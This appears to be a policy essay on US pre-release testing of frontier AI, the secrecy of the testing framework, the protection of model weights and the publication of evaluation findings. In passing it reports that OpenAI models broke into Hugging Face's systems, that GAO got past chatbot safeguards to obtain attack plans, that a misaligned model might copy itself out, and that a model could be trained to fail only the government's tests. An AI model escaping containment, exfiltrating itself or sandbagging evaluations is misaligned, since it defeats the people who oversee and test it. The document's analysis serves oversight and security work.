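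The order's benchmark also covers only "advanced cyber capabilities". This part of the order does not address biology, chemistry or nuclear weapons, so a model could be very good at helping people grow viruses and still not count as a covered frontier model.

A classified benchmark makes agencies less dependent on companies' explanations of their models. A former federal official told CyberScoop that earlier government testing had involved a lot of hand-holding by the companies, which explained what they expected their models to do. An NSA specialist may also think of an attack that a company's staff would not.

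### What the 30 days come before

In the Federal Register text, the 30 days come before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", although news reports usually describe them as the period before public release. These partners are organisations that get early access to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. Another part of the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as places that need better defensive tools.

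Suppose a developer plans to give a new model to selected banks and power companies on 1 October. Under the order, it could offer the model to the government from 1 September. The public would get the model some time after 1 October, and the order doesn't limit how long that second stage may last. A developer that takes part in both stages can therefore expect a delay of more than 30 days, unless it runs the government's tests alongside its own work on the model.

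The scheme is voluntary. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. It also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer that thinks the NSA has set the threshold too low can't sue under it. The NSA may test a public model much as any customer could, but the order doesn't oblige a developer to give it access to an unreleased one. Breaking Defense therefore overstated the NSA's oversight when it reported that nobody can opt out.

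Developers nevertheless have reason to cooperate, because the government has shown it can use other laws. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which a nonprofit filed in the lawsuit over the framework, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau sent Anthropic a directive on 12 June, and within 90 minutes Anthropic had suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 worldwide. The government at first restored access to Mythos 5 only for trusted partners, then lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. The complaint adds that officials had never before used this export authority to control access to an AI model. After seeing this, other developers may not feel entirely free to refuse a voluntary test.

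### The civilian testers stop publishing

A week after the signing, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while they implemented the order. The article, republished by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter, as Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* points out. A White House spokeswoman responded with a general statement that agencies were working closely together.

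According to the same people, CAISI continued to test models internally. Some officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order had given a new group work that CAISI already did. OpenAI lobbied to preserve the centre, whereas a company with something to hide might have welcomed a tester that disclosed less. But OpenAI may simply have preferred a tester it knew to an unfamiliar intelligence agency.

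Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published on 8 November, later confirmed that the centre, by then called CAISSI, had stopped publishing its research. It also confirmed that Congress began asking why in August. The halt was supposed to last while officials implemented the order, but they had finished the framework more than three months earlier. The halt does not seem to have stopped the centre's outside partners from publishing, since Scale AI published its chemistry benchmark, DualChem, after the centre changed its name.

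CAISSI also has little money or independence. The Associated Press puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. On 12 October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of its senior officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. Some people told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. But one of its new supervisors would be the official who reportedly told it to stop publishing.

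### A finished framework that stayed private

On 3 August a White House official told reporters that the framework for testing AI models was complete. The official acknowledged that it was unclassified but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others the next day. It was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

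The public doesn't know which companies take part. In August, the NSA's deputy director wouldn't name them (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

It isn't clear which kinds of model the framework covers. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes it as a review of certain models whose code the developer keeps private, but the order has no such limit. If the framework leaves out open-weight models, anyone could download a model as capable as the ones under review before the government had tested it. Outsiders can't tell whether this gap exists without reading the framework.

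On 7 August, Protect Democracy, the nonprofit Allen writes for, used the Freedom of Information Act, the US law on public access to government records, to ask four agencies for the framework. It also asked for the names of the participants, the scheme's legal authority, and the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, a related clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate fixes for software flaws. It sued on 1 September.

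The government first responded within two weeks, releasing 132 pages that were nearly all blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, learned little from them except that Kratsios and the government's chief technology officer had taken part in the discussions.

On 30 October the government refused to release anything more. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that this came despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. The fullest account is from a small news site, Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), which summarises the letter and the accompanying list of documents. Officials had found 30 records with a total of 60 pages and withheld every page:

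- The framework itself is seven pages long and dated 31 July. Officials cited national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the privacy of internal and presidential discussions.
- A draft executive order from 24 May is also seven pages long. It is the only record they offered on the scheme's legal authority, and they withheld it as a private discussion.
- The other 28 records are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access. Officials cited national security, the 2015 law and commercial confidentiality.

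The list shows that messages about trusted partners began on 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were approving partners before they had finished the rules. The messages continued until 17 September, averaging more than two a week. Officials said the partners' names came from confidential customer lists. This suggests that developers mostly propose their own customers, which would make it hard for a small hospital or a volunteer software project to get early access unless it already buys from one of these companies.

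The national security claim is odd because that exemption applies only to information that officials have properly classified, and in August an official had described the framework as unclassified. Perhaps only a few lines are secret, or perhaps someone classified the document later. The Obama administration's order on classification allows officials to classify a document even after a records request, if a senior official is involved and considers each document separately. Bot Mutiny quotes the letter as using the phrase "grave damage to national security", which matches none of the order's three levels, though this may just be careless drafting.

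The claim about private discussions also looks weak for a finished framework that officials have discussed with several companies. It is stronger for the draft order, which apparently includes legal advice. No court appears to have ruled on any of these claims.

### What 3 successes in 10 can tell a reader

In the British tests, Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version later did so in 6 of 10. These figures let readers check what the test shows without helping anyone carry out any of the steps.

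The observed success rate is 30%, but ten attempts are not many. If the model's true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of exactly k successes in n attempts is

P(k) = n! / (k! (n − k)!) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

This formula shows which true rates fit the result. If the true rate were 7%, the model would succeed three or more times only about 3% of the time, and if it were 65%, three or fewer successes would be about as rare. Rates below 7% or above 65% fit even less well, so the usual 95% range runs from about 7% to 65%. The institute would have needed about 80 attempts to measure a rate near 30% to within ten percentage points.

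The width of this range matters because an attacker can try again after failing. With five independent attempts, a model with a true rate of 7% would succeed at least once about 30% of the time. With a true rate of 30%, the chance rises to 83%, and with 65% it is over 99%. A network defender would plan differently for a 30% chance of a breach than for a 99% chance. Repeated attempts are riskier against a real company than in a test, though, because a failed attack may alert the company's security staff.

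The newer version, which had 6 successes to the first version's 3, is probably better, but this test alone doesn't prove it. The range for the newer version is about 26% to 88%, which overlaps heavily with the range for the first. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them, the newer one would have six or more about 18% of the time by chance.

If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need about a 96.3% chance of success on each step to have a 30% chance of finishing the attack, and about 98.4% to have a 60% chance. A small gain in reliability could therefore double the number of completed attacks. This calculation is rough, because real steps differ in difficulty and a model can sometimes recover from a mistake, but it shows why a model's score on a long attack can rise quickly when its individual skills have barely changed.

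Someone who knows only that the NSA has called a model a covered frontier model can do none of this. If, for example, the threshold were success in at least five of ten attempts, a model with a true success rate of 40% would reach it by luck about 37% of the time, and one with a true rate of 60% would miss it about 17% of the time. A developer whose model was classed as covered would want to know how many attempts the testers made, and that number would not help an attacker.

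### What each side wants to protect

TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued* reports that the White House argues parts of the evaluation need to stay secret and national security tests could contain classified information. Several good reasons support this argument.

The strongest reason for classifying these tests is the content of the test items. An NSA test may draw on what the agency knows about foreign hackers or unpatched flaws. A realistic practice network may resemble a real one closely enough that an attacker could learn from it where to look. Published items could also end up in training data, as with any held-out benchmark.

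Developers could also game a public threshold. A company that wants to avoid restrictions might train its model to score just below the cut-off. If that made the model worse at hacking in general, the public would be safer, but the model might instead learn to fail only the NSA's tests. The company would need to know something about the tests to train for that, so this risk is mainly another reason to hide the test items, and a weaker reason to hide the threshold. Because the review is voluntary, a company can also avoid it by not taking part.

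Officials could also argue that a list of trusted partners would help thieves identify which organisations hold a powerful hacking model that isn't yet public. This seems a better reason for secrecy than protecting customer lists, though it applies only until the model is released.

Protect Democracy argues that Congress can't oversee a programme whose terms it hasn't seen, and that the public can't tell whether officials favour certain companies. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) thinks the unpublished framework violates the rule of law and could become as restrictive as a licence. Ropes & Gray says foreign developers may face objections from their own governments if they send a model to an American intelligence agency for secret tests. An article that Protect Democracy (2026) attached to its court papers warns that a process based on White House discretion could become permanent without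 any outside input.

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI and two independent groups published detailed accounts within about six weeks. Protect Democracy points out that safety researchers who study how models escape from isolated environments can't know whether the government's review tests for this. The government has somewhat more reason for secrecy than OpenAI did, because a benchmark has to work again on the next model, while an account of a past incident can leave out whatever is still exploitable. But officials could confirm that they test for such escapes without revealing how.

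The government and its critics disagree less than they seem to, because the government has good reasons to keep the test secret, while the critics mostly want to see the rules around it. Protect Democracy is not asking for the classified benchmark or the thresholds. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that parts of the framework may need to stay secret. According to The Next Web, the groups behind that letter disagree about almost everything else in technology policy. In August, senators asked for public standards and suggested that officials put anything secret in a classified annex (Senator Schiff's office, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026).

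A fair division would look something like this:

| Part | Publish? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Test items and practice networks | No | They can reveal methods, targets and unfixed flaws |
| Exact threshold | No, but describe it in words | Developers need to know what kind of ability counts, and don't need a score to aim for |
| Number of attempts, time and tools | Yes | Readers need them to judge a result, and attackers gain nothing |
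| Result for a named model | Yes, at release or after any urgent fix | Customers and defenders need it |
| Names of trusted partners | After the model's release | Thieves could use an early list, but the public should be able to check for favouritism |
| Rules for choosing partners | Yes | Organisations need to know how to apply |
| Procedure and legal authority | Yes | Congress and the courts need them, and they contain no attack methods |

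Publishing a result at release is the most debatable entry, since criminals could use it to choose a model. But the developer's advertising often helps them do that already, and hospitals and banks can also use the score to judge how urgently they need to fix their systems.

The seven-page framework probably belongs mostly in the last two rows. If it also contains a threshold, officials could black out that line and release the rest. They claim that no part of any of the 30 records can be separated and released. That is hard to believe of the framework, which is supposed to explain a voluntary scheme to the companies that might join it.

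Publication would not solve everything, since readers of the British results still have to trust that the institute ran the tests properly and that the practice network was a reasonable model of a real one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to trust institutions about high-stakes AI without evidence they can verify. Someone with a clearance who doesn't work for the NSA would have to verify the secret parts of a cyber test.

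Another part of the US government has tried partial publication. In November 2026 Congress's auditor, GAO, released the results of secret tests in which its staff asked Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok for help planning physical attacks. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that GAO got past the safeguards of all four and that outside experts judged the plans workable. GAO withheld the prompts, the detailed instructions and the name of the model behind each plan. Withholding the names did little harm, because GAO ran only one test on each model, too few to rank them reliably. The NSA's benchmark is meant to pick out particular models, so its results would mean little without their names.

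## Studying how to protect model weights

Testing a model and limiting who can use it achieve much less if someone can steal it. Most of a developer's safeguards run on its own servers, where classifiers screen conversations and staff can close suspicious accounts. A thief who copies the weights to other computers avoids these safeguards. The model's trained refusals come with the weights, but *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that a thief could remove them and distribute the unrestricted model.

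A thief also avoids most of the cost of developing a model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024), cites an estimate of $78 million for training GPT-4 and puts the cost of running a model at less than half a cent for about 750 words.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reported no documented case of such a theft up to December 2025, although RAND counts at least one earlier leak of a leading model. The lack of public cases is only mildly reassuring, because national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public.

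### RAND's five levels

RAND's report gave companies a common scale for model security, which later research has adopted. Each level includes the protections of the levels below it. Without a common scale, "secure" can mean safe from amateurs at one company and safe from a foreign intelligence service at another.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds | Independent layers of defence |
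|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who pick targets at random | Multifactor login, standard security products | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews | Not specified |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few people with access, software that lets them use the weights without copying them | 2 |
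| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Weights on separate machines, hardware limits on how much data can leave | 4 |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, armed guards, nobody working alone | 8 |

RAND counts a layer of defense as independent only if the security team believes it would hold after all the others had failed. If each independent layer had a 50% chance of failing against some attacker, two layers would both fail 25% of the time, and eight would all fail about 0.4% of the time. But if one administrator can switch off all eight, an attacker can defeat them all by bribing that administrator.

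The report also lists 38 ways of reaching the weights, in nine groups that include stolen passwords, compromised suppliers, bribery and armed break-ins. A company has to defend against all nine groups, because secure software doesn't prevent a physical break-in. RAND judged eight of the routes feasible only for the two most capable classes of attacker, and a security team used to dealing with criminals may never have considered those eight routes.

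Much of this knowledge came from people who couldn't tell RAND everything they knew. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at AI companies and six government information security specialists. To list an attack route, it normally required either public evidence that someone had used the route or a majority of the experts who commented to think it likely. For a few advanced routes, it accepted the word of several experts that states had used them, although the evidence wasn't public. This was a sensible way to publish a warning, but readers can't check those entries.

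The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. Their opinions about the top two levels ranged from the belief that SL3 measures would stop anyone to the belief that nothing could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Secrecy may explain part of this disagreement, since experts who have seen different classified cases can't easily compare them.

### Designs for the highest level

In 2024 RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably need help from the national security community. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project founded in March 2025, wants AI developers to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029. In the group's first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) plan for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people, up to $1 billion and years to work. Security officials from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, as did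 Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency.

The draft's design disconnects the whole research network from the internet. Inside that network, the weights stay in smaller "weight enclaves", each in a single building, which run only code that the company has tested and signed. The cables out of an enclave carry so little data that a thief who got past every other defence still couldn't send the weights out through them. Staff who need to move more data must carry it on encrypted storage devices. The draft treats a misaligned model as a kind of insider threat, and the same measures would hinder one that tried to copy itself out.

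According to the draft, these measures might prevent companies from training one model across several sites, because the sites would have to exchange too much data. It also notes that the built-in protections of commercial AI chips aren't meant to withstand a physical attack. The draft sets out five tiers of staff vetting, but Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet people well enough without the government.

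RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) sounds more optimistic, saying that companies could build an SL5 data centre today with proven technology. The two RAND reports conflict less than they seem to, because the new design is only for running a finished model. It relies on fixed software, few outside connections and devices that let data pass in only one direction. Researchers training the next model couldn't work under those limits. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It has not yet been built, and RAND advises starting detailed design and prototyping.

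Even perfect protection for the weights would leave a developer's methods exposed. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extend the five levels to these methods in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. They report that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a rival who learned two years' worth of improvements could train a comparable model with about an eighth of the computing power. An employee can reveal such a method in a conversation, but can't do the same with a large model's weights because nobody can memorise them.

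### What companies say about their own security

In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, last updated in October 2026, Anthropic says it aims to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", but that it can't guarantee any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an independent review, quotes the company's list of the attackers it means. The list includes criminals, corporate spies, employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods, but leaves out states that develop a new attack for a particular target. Protection against the listed attackers roughly corresponds to RAND's SL3. The review criticises Anthropic for not setting a measurable threshold.

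In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. But by October it had built a prototype of its main research systems under extreme security, mostly to learn how much the security would slow work down, and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had not added physical security to match, so the prototype is better evidence of how much SL5 would slow work than of whether the defences would hold.

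Other developers' positions are harder to compare. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says some have made no public security commitments. A speaker in *Security*, a May 2025 talk published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimated that most leading companies were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. This is one person's estimate and is 18 months old, but no independent assessment of a named company against the five levels appears to be public. Governments also don't appear to have published a level for the computers where they keep borrowed models.

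In a letter published in April by the Office of Senator Banks (2026), senators asked AI companies whether they could protect their weights from Chinese attackers and how many people had access to them. The second question is more useful because a number is harder to fudge. At SL3, RAND would let at most 20 people copy the weights.

### Which research can be public

Research on architecture, standards and hardware can mostly be public, and some of it has to be. A chipmaker needs years to add a security feature and will want several customers for it, so companies can't each develop their requirements in secret. At a July 2026 workshop held by NIST (2026), speakers from the SL5 Task Force, RAND and CAISI presented their competing or overlapping standards alongside engineers from chip and cloud companies.

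Work on defensive software can also start in public. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking a model's outputs for signs that someone is using them to smuggle out the weights, to make covert theft take days or years instead of minutes or hours. Researchers can develop such a method on a model that anyone may download. Anthropic has since built a prototype of a related check, which confirms that outputs on its live systems come from a particular set of weights.

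The results of a penetration test, in which hired experts try to break into a live system, have to stay with the system's owner because they list ways to get in. From SL3 upwards, RAND recommends using an elite outside team that sees the design and code and receives an employee's login. At SL4, the team should also have experience dealing with foreign intelligence services.

Anthropic redacts its public roadmap, partly to avoid telling attackers about its current protections, but lets all its full-time employees read the full version. A disloyal employee could therefore still leak the details, and RAND's experts agreed that insiders are a major risk.

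The third kind of research covers whom state attackers are targeting, what tools they have and how they choose their way in. Intelligence agencies classify much of it because a precise warning can reveal how they got the information, and the attacker would then change methods. But without this information, companies have to design their defences around the attacks that someone happened to detect.

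### Would this data centre withstand a state?

An AI company asking this question about a data centre it already uses could first have its engineers compare the building with RAND's levels and the SL5 draft. This comparison requires no secret information and may already show that the answer is no. The company could then hire a penetration-testing team and ask the government who is likely to attack.

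A break-in by the test team shows the company that its defenses can be beaten, but a failed attempt tells it much less about whether they would stop a stronger attacker. Ten testers working for three months put in 2.5 person-years. The attacker in the SL5 draft has 1,000 people, who would put in 2,000 person-years over two years, or 800 times as much. That attacker may also have tools that the testers have never seen.

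The people involved can't all receive the same information:

| Who | What they can learn |
|---|---|
| Penetration team | Design, code and a staff login, under contract |
| Uncleared engineers | The flaws they have to fix, and unclassified warnings |
| Cleared security staff | Intelligence on likely attackers, if an agency agrees that they need it |
| Company directors | The overall result, serious unfixed flaws and the cost of fixing them |
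| Customers and the public | The standard, the date, who tested what and for how long, and the result after urgent fixes |

Suppose an intelligence agency learns that a foreign service can get into the data centre through one model of cooling controller, but the engineer who looks after the controllers has no clearance. Agencies commonly deal with this by writing a second version of a report that leaves out the source. The engineer might receive a note telling her to disconnect that model by Friday and search the logs for a particular pattern.

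The note is enough for her to remove the controller, but it doesn't explain the attack. She can't tell whether another manufacturer's controller has the same weakness, or whether blocking the connection would work as well as removing the device. A cleared colleague can check her plan against the full report and tell her whether it is good enough, without saying why. In an emergency that threatens lives or national defence, an agency head may disclose classified information directly to people without clearance.

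The agency could instead publish the warning, which would reach every company with that controller and reveal less about which company the attackers had chosen, but would also alert the attackers. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA publicly warned of a different threat, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). They said six China-based AI firms had extracted abilities from leading American models through distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. Distillation copies some of what a model can do without touching its weights. Publication made sense here because any engineer at an AI company could look for the signs, and the companies had seen much of the activity themselves. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes warnings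 from companies to the government.

Companies are also hiring people who know how spies work. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA. Former intelligence officers can help their colleagues choose the right defences, but their knowledge will slowly go out of date unless their new employer can give them access to current intelligence.

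The company still has to convince outsiders that the building is secure. The SL5 draft borrows its construction rules from government secure rooms, but it lets the company's chief security officer approve the building. An outside assessor would be more convincing, particularly one the company can't dismiss after a bad result. The assessor could read the penetration team's report and publish a statement of what the team tested and which class of attacker the building should stop. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* argues that a common standard would help companies demonstrate their security to investors, insurers and customers. The assessor could honestly claim, at most, that the building meets the standard and that a capable team failed to break in.

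### Should the defences be secret?

Security engineers have distrusted hidden defences since 1883, when the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A defence that works only while its design is secret fails once the design leaks. This argument is especially strong when the attacker is a state, which can spend years studying a target or place an employee inside it. RAND tells defenders at SL3 to assume that the attacker may have studied the system for longer than its developers did. Publishing a design also lets outsiders find its mistakes before it is built.

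However, a company can't move a data centre's walls or replace thousands of chips as quickly as a user can replace a stolen cipher key, which takes seconds. Some defences also work only if the intruder doesn't know about them. A honeypot, for example, could be a fake copy of the weights that sets off an alarm when someone opens it, though many of RAND's experts thought honeypots ineffective. Secrecy can also make an attacker spend longer exploring, which gives defenders more chances to notice the intrusion. RAND wants companies at SL4 to treat important details of their defences as sensitive, though it published the measures they should take.

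A company should choose a security architecture that would still protect the weights if an attacker knew the design, then publish it so that others can look for mistakes. It should keep secret the details that are easy to change or depend on surprise, such as alarm settings, guard schedules and the location of honeypots.

Research on compressing models shows why publishing a weakness can help defenders. RAND suggests, as an example for SL4, limiting the data that leaves the protected machines each year to 5% of the weights' size. At that rate, copying the weights would take 20 years. But *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) reports shrinking models more than 16-fold with little loss, which would cut that to less than 15 months. RAND had already advised assuming at least a tenfold reduction, so a careful defender would have had some margin. A defender who hadn't allowed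 for compression can now tighten the limit, while a capable state might have found the technique without the paper.

The argument for publishing a vulnerability is weaker when defenders can't act on it. A company can lower a data limit in an afternoon, but a flaw in a chip's design may remain unfixed until the next generation of chips. Researchers who find such a flaw should first tell the manufacturer and the affected data centres privately, and the details may have to stay secret for years.

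## Getting results out

When a team finishes a test in a secure room, someone has to decide what may leave the room and in what form. The form matters because the developer's engineers, government officials and outside scientists need different parts of the same finding.

### Six ways out

In formal prepublication review, an author sends officials the whole manuscript, and they can demand cuts. American courts strictly enforce the duty to submit. In 1977, Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. The government did not claim in court that the book revealed any secrets, but in 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take everything he had earned from it.

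Testers can also write a summary at a lower classification, as NNSA did with its list of nuclear warning signs for Anthropic. It is best to write the summary alongside the full report, while the author still remembers which findings depend on secret sources.

Redacting a paper works when the dangerous part is small and easy to separate, such as a genetic sequence, but works badly when the method is itself the discovery.

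A paragraph in a developer's system card reaches the public when customers are deciding whether to use the model. But the developer writes the card and can pick one reassuring sentence from a long, worrying evaluation. Outside testers should insist on approving any sentence that names them.

A private briefing is faster, but its contents may not stay private for long. In 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a serious flaw in the system that turns website names into network addresses. He told the main software makers privately, and they released fixes together on 8 July. He planned to explain the flaw in August, but other people worked it out, and the details were online within two weeks of the fixes.

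Finally, a developer can ship a fix without explaining it. IBM did this in the 1970s with DES, an encryption method that became a US government standard. The National Security Agency helped with the design, and neither IBM nor the agency would explain certain tables of numbers in it. Critics suspected a hidden weakness. Around 1990, academics published a way of attacking such ciphers and found that the tables protected DES against it. An IBM designer later confirmed that his team had known about the attack since 1974. The unexplained fix protected DES, but it caused years of suspicion and left other designers unaware of the danger. Similarly, an AI company that quietly blocks a dangerous line of questioning does nothing to protect its competitors' models.

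A team can share the same finding through several routes. For example, it might brief the developer immediately, wait for the fix, and publish a redacted paper three months later.

### A release number at Los Alamos

The Los Alamos study of novices making proinsulin shows what an official release looks like from outside. The laboratory's July 2025 article about it ends with the code LA-UR-25-26070. LA-UR stands for Los Alamos Unlimited Release, 25 is the year, and the rest is a serial number. The article doesn't explain the review behind the code, but reviews at the weapons laboratories generally go like this:

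1. The author submits the text and states who paid for the work, who took part and where it will appear.
2. A colleague trained in classification compares the text with official guides to what is secret.
3. Specialists look at anything that touches on weapons, export controls or a possible patent. An outside partner may also check for its own confidential information, if the agreement allows.
4. A manager approves the release.
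5. The laboratory assigns a number, and the author may publish that version. A substantial change means another review.

The serial numbers appear to start near 20000 each January. If so, this article was roughly the laboratory's 6,000th release of 2025, which works out to nearly 50 releases per working day, so most reviews must be quick.

A release number means that reviewers found nothing they had to withhold, not that anyone checked the science. Readers couldn't tell how small the study was until the preprint appeared about five months later. Los Alamos National Laboratory did disclose that its own research fund had paid for the study and that its ethics board had approved it. Outsiders can use release numbers to count what was released, but the numbers don't show what reviewers cut or refused.

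A team can avoid some trouble by asking the reviewer, before the experiment starts, which results would be hard to release. It should also submit the paper and the press article together, so the public gets the claim and the evidence at the same time.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011, two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which often stand in for people in flu research. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other in Wisconsin. H5N1 had killed about 60% of people with confirmed infections but rarely spread between people. Fouchier described his result at a conference in September and submitted a paper to *Science*. Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*.

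The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to read both papers. On 20 December it announced the board's advice to publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. The board could not enforce this, but the journals were willing to consider it if the government found a way to give the full versions to people who needed them, such as health officials who wanted to know which changes to watch for in wild viruses.

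No such system existed. Officials would have had to decide who kept the full text, who qualified to read it, and what to do if a reader passed it on. Indonesia and Vietnam, where the original viruses came from, had an obvious claim to see the results. American law made restricted sharing harder. The work wasn't classified, so people could have requested the government's copies under the Freedom of Information Act. Export controls might also have applied to the withheld details, because the exclusion for fundamental research depends on open publication.

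In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought 22 experts, mostly flu and public health specialists, to Geneva. They concluded that redaction wasn't practical and that both papers should eventually appear in full. The American board met again on 29 and 30 March to read revised versions and hear a classified briefing. Fouchier's revision made it clearer that ferrets infected through the air had not died of his virus. The board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Fouchier still needed an export licence from the Dutch government before he could send *Science* his final version. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

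Michael Osterholm, a board member who opposed publishing Fouchier's paper, complained that the March meeting had been one-sided and aimed at escaping a difficult situation. He had a point, since nobody could set up the board's first choice, restricted sharing, in time. The board could then only support publishing everything or keep the details from people who were trying to prevent a pandemic. Nobody knows whether restricted sharing would have worked.

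A team should therefore agree on its sharing rules before it has a finding to share. The rules should cover who keeps the full version, who qualifies to see it, what they must sign, how quickly they get an answer, who hears appeals and when the restriction ends. The team can then test the rules with a harmless file. For example, it can check whether a foreign health ministry is able to get the file within a week, since the same obstacles would hold up a real finding.

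### What evaluators may publish

AI companies made a similar mistake in 2026, when they promised access to embedded evaluators before settling what the evaluators could publish. Embedded evaluators work for an independent organisation but are based inside the company, with access similar to an employee's. Companies offer this access partly because they can't publish everything themselves, as Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains.

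In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. But Reuters later reported, citing two unnamed people, that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators published. The companies worried that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. By 8 October, Anthropic's position in some of the talks had reportedly softened.

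Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

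The contracts may matter more than these statements. Reuters, which saw one, reports that some existing contracts can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. An embedded evaluator learns almost everything from confidential sources, so if the contract defines confidential information as anything that isn't public, the company can block nearly any finding.

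Anthropic published clearer terms on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers. Evaluators in the first tier need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second and third don't, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions. Evaluators may dispute these publicly without revealing what was removed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, is in the third tier and has six staff inside the company. SecureBio is in the first, so Anthropic can block its review of the company's chemical and biological risk assessment. Anthropic can sensibly check such a review for hazardous details without having a general right to reject it.

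OpenAI signed up four evaluators in November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the terms for one of them, Apollo Research. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish something an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, but OpenAI won't confirm this and Apollo can't find the logs, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how that limits its conclusions.

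If an OpenAI employee approaches Apollo without prior approval, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. She adds that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI answers that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

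These terms are still better than those for METR's early pilot tests of GPT-4 and Claude, which it did under nondisclosure agreements with no right to tell outsiders what it found. But a right to publish doesn't remove the pressure to go easy on companies. METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that needing good relations with companies made it slower to challenge redactions. After investigating OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, stood by their findings but said that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting evaluators had influenced how they wrote and redacted their report.

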